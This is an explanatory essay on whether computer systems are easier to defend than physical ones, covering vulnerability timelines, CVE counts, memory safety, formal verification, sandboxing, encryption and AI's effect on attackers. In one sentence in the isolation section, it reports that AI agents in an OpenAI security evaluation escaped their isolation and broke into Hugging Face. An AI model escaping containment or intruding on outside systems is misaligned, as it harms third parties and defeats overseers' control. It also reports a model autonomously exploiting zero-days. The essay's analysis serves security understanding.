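# Is the Digital World Easier to Defend than the Physical One?

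## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Computer security keeps computers, networks and the data on them usable by their owners and closed to everyone else. Much older trades pursue the same aim in the physical world with locks, guards, fire codes and quarantine. As AI systems get better at both breaking into computers and helping with dangerous biology, the comparison has started to matter for policy because it bears on where protection is most urgent.

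Several writers on AI risk claim, in one form or another, that harm should be easier to contain when it begins in a computer system than when it begins in the physical world. They argue that people built every computer system, so people can in principle understand all of it and change it. For example, a company that finds a mistake in its program can correct it and send the correction to every customer overnight. On this view, if things go badly wrong, people can also switch the system off, disconnect it from the network and restore it from a saved copy, which nobody can do with a human body, a city or a river.

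"Defend" covers at least four different jobs, and a defender can be good at one and very bad at another. Prevention is keeping the intruder out. Containment is stopping harm that has already begun from spreading. Repair is returning things to how they were before the harm. The fourth job is limiting the worst case, meaning the largest disaster that could plausibly happen, which has little to do with the average one.

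A defender can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A hospital that loses its files to an intruder and restores them from backup within a day has failed at prevention and done well at repair. A shop that throws an intruder out within the hour, but after the intruder has copied the customer list, has contained the break-in but can't repair the damage, because it can't undo the copying. And a country might withstand ten thousand small break-ins a year but still be vulnerable to a single attack that disables its payment system.

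Each job also needs its own evidence. Prevention is measured by how often attackers get in, containment by how many machines a harm reaches before somebody stops it, and repair by how long recovery takes and what is permanently lost. The worst case is the hardest to judge because very large disasters are rare, so a decade without one is only weak evidence that the next decade will also pass without one.

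### The life of one vulnerability

Most computer security terms describe stages that a single mistake goes through, so they are easiest to learn by following one mistake. The example below, including its dates, is invented.

A small company sells a program called Parcelbook, which warehouses use to send delivery lists to drivers. On 12 March 2019, one of its programmers writes a few lines that copy a customer's address into a slot 200 characters long, and forgets to check that the address fits. A longer address spills over into neighbouring memory, where the computer keeps track of what to do next. Anyone who chooses the extra characters carefully enough can make the computer run their own commands. Parcelbook now has a vulnerability, or flaw, which is something in a program that lets a person do what its owner did not intend. The program still works, so nobody notices the flaw, and over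 five years Parcelbook ends up on 40,000 computers.

On 3 June 2024 a security researcher finds the flaw in Parcelbook, though someone else could easily have found it first. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of why organisations do and don't install fixes, lists the usual finders: the software maker's own staff, outside researchers whom companies reward through "bug bounty" schemes, criminal gangs, and governments. Criminals and spies have good reason to keep their discoveries secret, so the date of first discovery is often unknown. A spy agency, for example, might have found Parcelbook's flaw in 2021.

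The researcher then writes a short program that sends an overlong address and takes control of a test machine. That program is an exploit, a working method for using the flaw. Many flaws never get an exploit, and writing one can take far more skill than finding the flaw.

On 10 June the researcher writes to the company, which replies on the 14th. The two agree to an embargo, a period in which both keep the flaw secret while the company prepares a fix. The company releases the fix, or patch, on 30 August and announces the flaw the same day. If a criminal had found the flaw in July and started using it, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers first use before a fix exists. (Usage varies a little. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair tools, calls any flaw a zero-day until its patch appears, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack.) From 30 August it is an N-day,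 a public flaw that has a fix but that attackers can still exploit wherever nobody has installed the fix.

Publishing the fix also helps attackers. Anyone can compare the old version of Parcelbook with the new one, see which lines changed and work out what was wrong with them. On 4 September a stranger does this and posts a second exploit online. With open-source software, whose code anyone may read, attackers can see the fix even before it is released. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) described how Firefox developers put a security patch into a public code store first, then merged it into the release versions, and only after that shipped the update to users.

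Installing the patch on a home laptop often takes one click. For an organisation, *To Patch or Not to Patch* lists six tasks: learning that the patch exists, scanning for affected machines, deciding what to fix first, testing the patch, rolling it out, and checking that it installed correctly. This work depends on somebody knowing which machines the organisation owns. One warehouse chain completes the tasks by 20 September. The last copy of the old Parcelbook remains on an unrecorded computer in a back room until a new manager throws the computer out on 2 February 2026.

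Security researchers have tried to standardise these dates. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a framework called VTEM, which names nine of them, from the day a flaw enters the code to the day an organisation installs the solution, and subtracts one from another to get measures of speed:

| Measure | How to compute it | Parcelbook |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor response time | acknowledgement minus notification | 4 days |
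| Time to patch | solution minus notification | 81 days |
| Total time to patch | solution minus discovery | 88 days |
| Time of exposure, warehouse chain | installation minus solution | 21 days |
| Time of exposure, last machine | installation minus solution | 521 days |

Time of exposure is what most people call the patch gap, and it varies widely in practice. Only 32% of British businesses have a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The 81 days are also plausible. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) describes a real flaw in the Apache James mail server that received a reserved official number in August 2017 and a fix about ten weeks later, in October. But software makers seldom publish the dates VTEM needs, according to its designers, who tested it on flaws they knew at first hand.

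Patching belongs under prevention, though it is easy to confuse with repair. A patch stops future intruders from using a vulnerability. It does nothing about an intruder who used it last week and is still inside, or about files that intruder has already taken.

### How flaws get numbers, and which ones attackers use

Parcelbook's flaw would also have received a number, something like CVE-2024-12345. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a voluntary international programme that gives each publicly known flaw one name, so that a software maker, a hospital and a government know they are discussing the same flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the programme and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) lists software makers, open-source projects, researchers, bug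 bounty companies and national response teams among the organisations that assign numbers. The finder asks one of them for a number, which is "reserved", with nothing public attached, until it has a description and at least one public reference. It then becomes "published".

The rules also define what counts as a vulnerability. They exclude stealing or smashing a computer and flooding a website with traffic by brute force. They also exclude software written to be malicious from the start, although a legitimate product that an attacker has secretly altered may qualify. A count of CVE numbers is therefore a count of the mistakes that somebody found and reported, not of attacks or of all the mistakes that exist.

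This matters for reading the recent figures. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two tallies for the year to mid-November 2026, 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, against 48,150 in the whole of 2025. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported a forecast of 96,000 for all of 2026, which both tallies had passed with six weeks to go. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. The count doubled mainly because people looked harder, not because software became twice as faulty in a year.

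To find out which flaws attackers use, defenders turn to a second and much shorter list, CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for including a flaw: a CVE number, reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it in a real attack, and a clear action for owners to take, such as installing an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on honeypots, the decoy machines that defenders set up to be attacked. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines does not count, nor does publishing a demonstration exploit. An entry therefore shows that attackers tried to exploit a flaw, but not necessarily that they succeeded. The catalogue also leaves out flaws that have no known remedy or whose exploitation nobody has detected.

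0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counts 1,814 flaws with a repair deadline in the catalogue by early December 2026. That is the total since 2021, compared with roughly 100,000 new CVE numbers in a single year. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Cisco's Talos unit showing that published flaws rose 105% over a year while additions to the catalogue rose 37%. VulnCheck, however, finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit is stable at about 1.4%. A stable share of a doubled total should also double, which is hard to reconcile with a 37% rise. The two organisations are probably using different lists of exploited flaws, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

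The catalogue has legal force for part of the US government. On 10 June, CISA (2026) directed civilian federal agencies to set their patching priorities by four things: whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives them. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports a new, shorter deadline of three days for fixes. In some cases agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, since patching a flaw doesn't repair the damage from an earlier attack.

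### The balance between attack and defence, and for whom

Arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage usually use the term "offense-defense balance". The term comes from military studies, where it compares what each side must invest to win, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) explains. In computer security, it means how much money, time and skill a defender needs to hold off an attacker who invests a given amount of them. The balance favours the attacker if stopping each dollar of attack takes ten dollars of defence, and the defender if it takes only ten cents.

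Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can also refer to how stable relations between rivals are, how much damage attacks do, or how difficult attacking is. So two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about "the balance", for example if break-ins get easier in the same year that the average break-in does less harm.

Even with the definition fixed, the balance means little unless we specify what is being defended. Suppose that four months after the Parcelbook patch, any given machine has a 99% chance of having it. Those are good odds for the owner of one machine. But for a warehouse chain with 500 machines, the chance that all of them have the patch is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and an intruder may need only one unpatched machine. This calculation treats the machines as independent. In practice, an IT department that patches one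 machine tends to patch them all, so the true chance is higher, though a forgotten computer in a back room may still be missed. Across all 40,000 copies, about 400 remain vulnerable. Losing 400 warehouse computers would barely affect the internet as a whole, but the effect could be larger if each of them started attacking others. This happens when somebody builds the exploit into a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step.

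Organisations also differ greatly. Murphy and Stone separate "leading-edge" organisations, such as the largest technology companies, from "trailing-edge" ones that run old software and barely staff their security roles. They cite a government survey in which only 40% of UK businesses had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password) and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year. A new defensive tool might shift the balance considerably at Google but not at all at a plumbing wholesaler that never installs it. A company that leaks its customers' card numbers also rarely bears their losses, so its level of defence can seem sensible to the company but terrible to outsiders.

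### Which physical world?

"The physical world" needs the same treatment, because it covers harms that have very little in common. A pathogen, for example, copies itself, so one infected traveller can lead to a million cases. Containing it means isolating the sick, tracing their contacts and vaccinating the rest faster than the infection spreads, and every week of delay makes the job larger.

A bomb does most of its harm in under a second. Rescuers can put out the fires and dig for survivors, but they have no spreading attack to contain, so defence has to happen almost entirely beforehand. Much of that defence consists of controlling materials. A radiological weapon requires radioactive material, as Murphy and Stone point out, and a new bioweapon requires access to a laboratory, whereas an attacker can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. Governments can't guard and count laptops the way they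 can radioactive material.

Even a skilled burglar has to turn up in person, can rob perhaps a house or two a night, and risks arrest each time. The owner can usually replace what was stolen, and an insurer often pays.

The choice of comparison can determine the answer. Computers look indefensible when a fast-moving worm is compared with a burglar, but very safe when a crashed laptop is compared with a pandemic. A fairer test matches harms that behave alike: a worm with a pathogen, an attack that wipes a company's disks with a bomb, and a theft from one bank account with a burglary. Even then, the two worlds overlap, because a digital attack can cause physical harm. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, technicians may recover every file within days, but a patient who needed surgery in the meantime is still harmed.

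## The case that digital systems favour the defender

People who think computers are easier to defend usually compare them with biology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, calls biology by far the most worrying area of AI misuse. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise testing, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people, and they rarely manage it in time. Amodei writes less about cyberattacks because they are much less likely to kill people, certainly on the scale of a biological attack, and because the balance between attack and defence "may be more tractable in cyber". He sees some hope that defenders could keep up with AI-led attacks, or even outpace them, if they invest enough.

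Amodei makes this claim cautiously. He also expects AI-led attacks to become an unprecedented threat to computer systems around the world, and thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any of them. The country with the most powerful AI could overwhelm everyone else's defences even if the technology favoured neither side. The hope for defenders applies only while both sides have AI of roughly similar strength.

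Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, goes much further in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was responding to a widely read scenario. In one version of it, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin thinks the "endgame" of computer security strongly favours defence. Many professionals think that true security is a lost cause, and that the best anyone can do is patch quickly and deter attackers by hoarding flaws to use against them.

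The argument depends on developers being able to search for flaws before attackers do. Today, strangers look for flaws in a program after a company releases it. If anyone could use a tool that finds nearly every flaw, developers could include it in the automatic tests that each code change must pass before release. An attacker who later ran the same tool on the released program would find nothing, because the developer would already have fixed every flaw it can detect. Buterin accepts that the transition could be difficult, since attackers would find many flaws to exploit if only they had a superhuman flaw-finder.

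Buterin makes two exceptions. The first is flaws that arise because it is hard to specify what a program should do. If a hospital's program lets every doctor open every patient's record, no tool can determine from the code alone whether the hospital intended that. The second is software where security isn't critical, because developers will probably use cheaper engineering to write more software rather than make it safer. On this view, neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive, because their owners know exactly what they want to prevent and have every reason to pay for protection.

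Buterin admits that this is more optimistic than mainstream thinking in cybersecurity. Part of the evidence is also weak. An AI research tool compiled figures showing a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, but it assumed top-quality security techniques, which most hospitals and ordinary businesses don't have in their software. Buterin's fallback argument is that if millions of superintelligent AIs couldn't write code without such flaws, they wouldn't be as powerful as the scenario assumes. This is a strong objection to the scenario, but it doesn't help organisations such as water companies defend their systems next year.

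The mechanism also has a timing problem, because it protects code that developers haven't released yet but doesn't fix the programs already running in power stations. An attacker can also use next year's tool on this year's release. Whether repeated searching ever uses up the flaws is a separate empirical question. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* offers early evidence from the cryptocurrency industry. It reports that total losses have not fallen, attacks on smaller projects are growing quickly, and most attackers adapt faster than most defenders. zkSecurity sells security reviews, so it has an interest in bad news. Its findings suggest that defenders don't have the advantage yet, but one industry's bad year doesn't refute the claim that they eventually will.

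The two writers also disagree about biology. Buterin thinks cleaner air, instant testing and stronger immunity could together cut the spread of airborne disease ten- to twentyfold. He is therefore arguing that both worlds can become defensible, and only Amodei says the digital world is easier to defend than the physical one. The case for Amodei's claim has to come from particular features of computers.

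### Fixes that cost nothing to copy

If a popular door lock has a design fault, somebody has to fit a new lock at every house that uses it. The makers of Parcelbook, the fictional delivery program with the overlong address, wrote one patch and could send it to 40,000 computers at almost no cost.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) includes this difference in a general account of when publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends largely on whether attackers would have found out anyway, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it. In software, all three factors tend to favour publishing. Attackers can often find a flaw without being told, so keeping it secret does little to stop them. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes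 the flaw completely. Downloaded programs then update themselves over the internet, and a fix to a website protects every visitor at once.

Their physical examples are much worse for the defender. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key of a large building from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change the locks by hand, building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible for publishing, but he came from computer security, where publishing is normal. Nobody can make a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

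Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that digital systems are generally the easiest to patch at scale, and that physical and social systems are often much harder to change. Amodei's comparison between computers and bodies is therefore one case of a wider pattern. But their argument implies only that learning of a particular flaw leaves defenders better off than they were before. Defenders could still be losing to attackers overall.

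Attackers can also copy their work easily. An exploit that works on one copy of Parcelbook works on all of them, whereas a burglar who has read about master keys still needs a key from each building. Easy copying therefore mostly raises the reward for being first, and which side that favours depends on how fast the fixes go out. Fixes are now numerous. *Android’s November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a single monthly update for Google's phone software. The worst of the flaws it fixed let an attacker run commands on a phone without its owner touching anything. Such an update can travel around the world in a minute, but it doesn't protect a phone until somebody installs it.

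Human habits can't be patched the way software can. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked the voice of a company's chief executive over the telephone, exploiting the useful habit of recognising people by voice. Because AI can imitate people so well, Shevlane and Dafoe expect its misuse to exploit social weaknesses more often than ordinary hacking does. A digital attack that reaches a computer by deceiving its user may therefore be as hard to fix as a physical one.

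### Removing whole classes of flaw

A patch removes one mistake, but engineers can sometimes make an entire kind of mistake impossible. This has few parallels in the physical world, where nobody can, for example, redesign the human body so that it can't catch respiratory viruses.

The Parcelbook flaw is a memory-safety flaw, the most notorious kind, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Older languages such as C and C++ let a programmer copy an address into a slot without checking that it fits. In Rust, a newer language, the slot normally carries a record of its own length, and the program stops if the data is too long, so the same mistake causes a crash instead of letting an attacker take over. Rust also will not build most programs that might keep using memory after giving it up, another mistake that attackers commonly exploit.

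Google has tried this on a very large scale. Its yearly count of memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 by 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google's own *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that such flaws made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. The industry's usual figure is about 70%. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, without rewriting all its old code.

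Google found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ code is close to 1,000 per million. The Rust rate is uncertain because it is based on a single flaw, and because the code is newer and people have had less time to search it. But even if the Rust code contained fifty more flaws, its rate would be about 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

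That one flaw was an overflow, like Parcelbook's, in a component for handling images. Google fixed it before release, and it would have been harmless on phones with Android's standard memory protection, which surrounds large blocks of memory with forbidden zones and crashes the program if it accesses one. Code written in a memory-safe language like Rust can still contain such flaws, though very few, because about 4% of Android's Rust code is marked "unsafe", which lets programmers bypass some of the checks, for instance to control hardware directly.

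Rust seems to be both safer and cheaper to use than C++, although safety usually costs money. This matters because the offence-defence balance is about cost. Vander Stoep finds that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google has to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

Memory safety has limits. More than 80% of Android's remaining flaws are of other kinds, such as a program that checks a password correctly and then shows the wrong person's files. C and C++ will also remain in use for a long time, in Android and nearly everywhere else. The November 2026 update alone fixed almost as many flaws of all kinds as the number of memory-safety flaws Google counted in all of 2019. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2019 figure covers only one kind of flaw and more people and AIs are now searching, but phones clearly still have flaws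 to find.

#### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification covers every possible input to a program, while testing covers only some. Engineers write a specification, an exact mathematical description of what the program should do, and then prove that the code does that and nothing else. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel, the core program that controls what every other program on a machine can access. Its proofs show that the code does exactly what the specification describes. In some versions, they also cover the machine code that the processor runs and show that one application can't alter another's data without permission, block its access to resources, or read its secrets. The project reports no correctness failures in the 10,000 verified lines since it finished the main proof in 2009. During the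 same period, its engineers found defects in every category of unverified code in the kernel.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually frank about what lies outside. The engineers take on trust about 340 lines of low-level code in the version for Arm processors and about 1,200 lines that start the system up. They assume that the hardware works as its makers describe and that nobody has tampered with it. They also assume that devices able to write directly to memory, as many network cards and disk controllers can, don't overwrite the kernel. And the proof of secrecy leaves out timing channels, in which an attacker learns a secret by measuring how long the computer takes to do something. seL4 adds that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't capture, which is close to Buterin's first exception.

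Proving software correct used to take experts years, but AI is speeding this up. In May 2026, Vitalik Buterin gave AI-assisted verification as a major reason for optimism, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*. One of the first substantial products of AI-assisted verification is lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs.

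*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes a programmer's attack on the verified program in April 2026. The programmer removed the proofs and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then gave the rest to an AI agent. The agent spent about 19 hours fuzzing the program, feeding it huge numbers of malformed files to see whether it would crash. After more than 105 million attempts, the agent had found no memory flaws in the program's own code, though it had found two bugs elsewhere.

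One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. That code used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a tiny file with an enormous stated size made the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug repeated Parcelbook's mistake in Lean's runtime, the software that underlies every Lean program and that the proof did not cover. To reserve memory, the runtime added 24 to the requested size. If the requested size was already the largest number the machine could hold, the sum wrapped round, like a car's odometer passing 999,999, and came out at 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and allowed the program to read far more than that into them.

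The proof checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean accepting a short, bogus proof of a theorem whose real proof took 13 million lines. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. But attackers will probably find more to exploit in the unproved code around a proof, because there is much more of it.

Attackers can also succeed without exploiting flaws in the code. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* attributes around 80% of one year's cryptocurrency losses to causes such as stolen keys and tricked employees, which no proof about code would have stopped. Proofs work very well on the parts of a system they cover. A defender who relies on them needs those parts to be small and everything dangerous to depend on them, which isolation can help achieve.

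### Isolating systems and restoring data

A phone runs each app in a sandbox, which lets the app reach its own files and little else. A malicious game then can't read the phone owner's bank details unless its makers also find a flaw in the sandbox. Companies divide their networks in the same way, so that a break-in on the reception desk's computer doesn't reach the payroll system, and some machines have no outside connection. Quarantining people is much more expensive because they need food and lose wages, and they sometimes escape.

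Buterin relies heavily on sandboxing, and by 2026 was combining it with proofs that code is correct. EtherWorld describes the plan as a small verified core surrounded by less important parts in sandboxes. A bug in one of the outer parts would do only local damage, because the verified core keeps the parts separate. The seL4 kernel is one such core.

But a perfectly sealed computer isn't much use, because somebody has to give it work, collect the results and install updates, and each of these needs an opening. Owners can also be wrong about how isolated a system is. In July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the independent evaluator METR reported in August. Isolation that has held for years against ordinary programs may not hold against an AI good at finding flaws.

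Defenders can also restore destroyed data from a backup, which is an exact copy, costs little, and can be stored in another country. This advantage in repair holds even when prevention and containment have both failed.

A backup has to be recent, clean and out of the intruder's reach. Suppose a hospital keeps nightly backups for 30 days, and an intruder enters quietly 45 days before doing any damage. Every backup may contain whatever the intruder left behind, so the staff can't just restore last night's system. They have to rebuild the machines from scratch and bring back only the patient records, which takes far longer. Ransomware gangs often look for the backups first, because victims who can restore their files have less reason to pay.

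Backups don't undo theft, and the designers of some systems choose to rule out restoration. Cryptocurrency transfers are normally final so that no bank or government can reverse them, which also makes thefts hard to reverse. EtherWorld lists several parts of such networks where a single exploit could permanently compromise billions of dollars.

### Encryption, and what AI found in autumn 2026

Encryption gives a defender a far larger advantage than any door or wall does, and probably the largest of any defence. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. A common key length is 128 bits, or 128 zeros and ones, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 different keys. An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none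 for the defender.

The weak point is the assumption that the attacker has to guess. Two strangers on the internet can't start with a shared secret, so they set one up with public-key methods, which depend on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. RSA, one of the oldest in wide use, works because computers can multiply two large prime numbers instantly but, as far as anyone knows, can't quickly recover them from the result. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist, and AI has recently become very good at coming up with clever mathematical ideas. One such idea could make an encryption method useless overnight, which isn't a risk with a steel door.

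In autumn 2026 rumours spread that AI companies had found a way to break RSA. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) tracked the rumours and found on 29 November that no AI company had published a new method of recovering an RSA key's primes, and nobody had shown a real-size key being broken. Old equipment with 1024-bit keys would have the least protection against such a method. The US standards agency NIST withdrew its approval of keys that short for new signatures at the end of 2013, and 2048 bits is now the usual minimum. By the usual estimates, a 2048-bit key takes about four billion times as much work to break as a 1024-bit key.

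OpenAI has published a result that sounds worse for encryption than it is. On 26 October 2026 its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether any set of answers to n yes-or-no questions satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the questions. There are 2^n possible sets of answers. Under the hypothesis, every method needs a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to n, so doubling the size of a large puzzle roughly doubles the exponent. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n.

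Theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support. Deployed encryption didn't depend on it in that way. Attackers have had a method of this slower-growing kind against RSA for decades, and defenders responded by choosing longer keys, which is why an RSA key needs 2048 bits when an ordinary key needs 128. To use the new algorithm against an ordinary 128-bit key, an attacker would first have to express the cipher as a 3-SAT puzzle with thousands of choices, and a modest improvement on a puzzle of that size could easily be slower than guessing the key. The larger question of whether such puzzles have truly fast solutions, known as P versus NP, is still open.

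Later results concerned the standards meant to replace RSA. Large quantum computers, which nobody has yet built, could break RSA, so NIST published replacement standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers by an internal version of Claude. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one of them describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack these two standards. The attack would still need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice methods. Hindustan Times' *AI didn't crack encryption that protects the internet* (2026) is similarly reassuring about people's messages and bank details.

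Some of the findings are not public, however. In early December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged government agencies and businesses to move to stronger encryption immediately. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that the warning followed private disclosures by AI companies about previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, adds that the disclosures came from OpenAI and Anthropic and are separate from the published papers. Government agencies said jointly that recent AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose remarks had fed the rumours, wrote that the breakthrough he knew about wouldn't put any deployed system in imminent danger. Outsiders can't check either statement while the findings are secret.

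The published results do not remove the defender's basic advantage. Ordinary 128-bit encryption is intact, and so is RSA at current key lengths, at least until someone builds a large quantum computer. But defenders have less reason than a year ago to assume that a method will stay safe for decades just because mathematicians have failed to break it. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, sees no immediate threat but an urgent need to prepare.

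Preparing is slow because replacing an encryption method means changing the systems at both ends of every connection that uses it, including those in cash machines and satellites. Governments have set deadlines running to 2035. Preparing also protects only messages sent after the change. Spies can record encrypted messages today and keep them until a method or machine can read them, and Martin notes that exposing some of those secrets could still do damage a decade from now.

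## The case that attackers keep the advantage, and the case for a rough balance

The mainstream view, which Buterin rejects, is that attackers have had the advantage since people first connected computers to each other. Others think neither side is far ahead. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about scale, because a company can be hard to break into while the internet as a whole is easy to attack.

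### Strong companies in a weak system

Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has twice worked on computer security at the White House, thinks we should ask under what conditions attackers have the advantage. Healey (2021) separates five frameworks for answering this question in *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*. His example is Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record what they do. A flaw in it exposed hundreds of millions of devices in December 2021.

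| Framework | What it compares | Log4j example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | one system and the threats to it | patching a single server |
| Dyadic-actor | one attacker and one defender | Russian military intelligence using the flaw against a particular target |
| Operational | two sides' hackers, often on networks neither owns | US Cyber Command trying to stop the Russian operation |
| Strategic | one state's campaign against another's | sabotaging Ukrainian computers as part of an invasion, or instead of one |
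| Systemwide | all attackers and all defenders | the worldwide effort to patch tens of millions of systems |

Healey places the attackers' lasting advantage in the systemwide framework. An attacker can build one tool and use it on everybody, so an attack that would lose money against one target can be profitable against many. Suppose a gang spends $200,000 on an attack that any given company has a 99.9% chance of resisting, and each successful break-in earns $100,000. Against one company, the gang can expect to earn only $100. Against 10,000 companies, it can expect ten break-ins that earn $1 million, for a profit of $800,000, even though every company has excellent defences.

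Healey gives several reasons why the system turned out this way. The internet's designers prioritised availability over security, and everything connected to it since has inherited that choice. Many organisations also run the same software. In one set of simulations, cascading failures became far more likely once a single exploitable flaw existed on 43% of machines, and the most popular programs run on a larger share than that. The network also depends on a few heavily connected hubs. It copes well with random breakdowns, but an attacker who took out 5 to 15% of the hubs at once could crash it. Finally, nobody can list every program that contains Log4j. A rich company may find its own copies, but its suppliers and customers often can't find theirs.

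Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, found that defence has improved on some measures, but incidents and losses have grown. According to the security company Mandiant, organisations took more than 400 days to detect and eject an intruder in 2011 and now take about a dozen. Software also has fewer serious flaws when testers first scan it. But since 2008 a typical firm has become 3.7 times more likely to have an incident, and the median loss has risen about fifteenfold. The largest companies are a third less likely to have an incident than they were, while small businesses are twice as likely.

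Reported losses could rise even if attackers weren't gaining on defenders. Firms now keep far more of their business on computers, so the same kind of break-in costs more, and they may also report a larger share of incidents. The loss figures still fit Healey's main point, because the best-defended companies have improved without bringing down the total.

The same economics can work for defenders. Healey recommends favouring measures that protect everyone at once, such as automatic Windows updates and end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Digital systems look promising because defences like these are easy to copy, but Healey complains that attacks have spread at scale faster than the defences have.

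### What AI does to the attackers' advantages

Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine arguments for each side and considers how AI would affect them, without reaching an overall verdict. Lohn considers AI at several levels of ability, from an error-prone assistant, the "status quo" in early 2025, to human experts and beyond. The lowest level is already out of date, so Lohn's expectations for expert-level AI are now the relevant ones. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, and the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human direction.

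The best-known argument that attackers keep the advantage is that they need only one success. They can try again after each failure, and a failure does them little harm unless it reveals their methods. Lohn imagines a defender whose better AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, facing an attacker whose worse AI finds only a thousand. If one of the thousand isn't among the million, the attacker has a way in. Even if the defender had fixed 99% of what the attacker found, ten ways in would remain.

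This example assumes that both AIs search more or less at random. If the better AI instead finds everything the worse one finds, the attacker has no flaws left to exploit. Buterin's hope that developers will find every flaw before release requires something close to this second case. Which case is more realistic depends on how flaws are distributed in real software and how similar the two searches are.

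Cost may also help the attacker. Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales* that the most capable AI is expensive to run and does better the longer it runs. A defender has to search everything, while an attacker can pick one part. If a thorough search costs $5,000 per program, a hospital with 400 programs would pay $2 million to search them all, but an attacker could search one for $5,000. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) also think costs may favour attackers, depending on who has access to the best tools and the computing power to run them.

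The hospital example is too pessimistic about standard software, because the maker can pay for one search on behalf of all its customers. It applies better to programs the hospital wrote itself and to the way it has connected and configured its machines, which nobody else will check. Withers also judges that, up to September 2025, AI had on balance helped defenders, mainly by monitoring more activity and reacting faster than people can.

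Defenders also have to keep their services running. A hospital can't restart its computers every time a patch arrives, and a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. An attacker whose tool crashes can usually try again. Lohn expects AI to reduce this disadvantage by testing updates against an organisation's own systems. That could help a lot, because installing a fix usually takes much longer than writing one.

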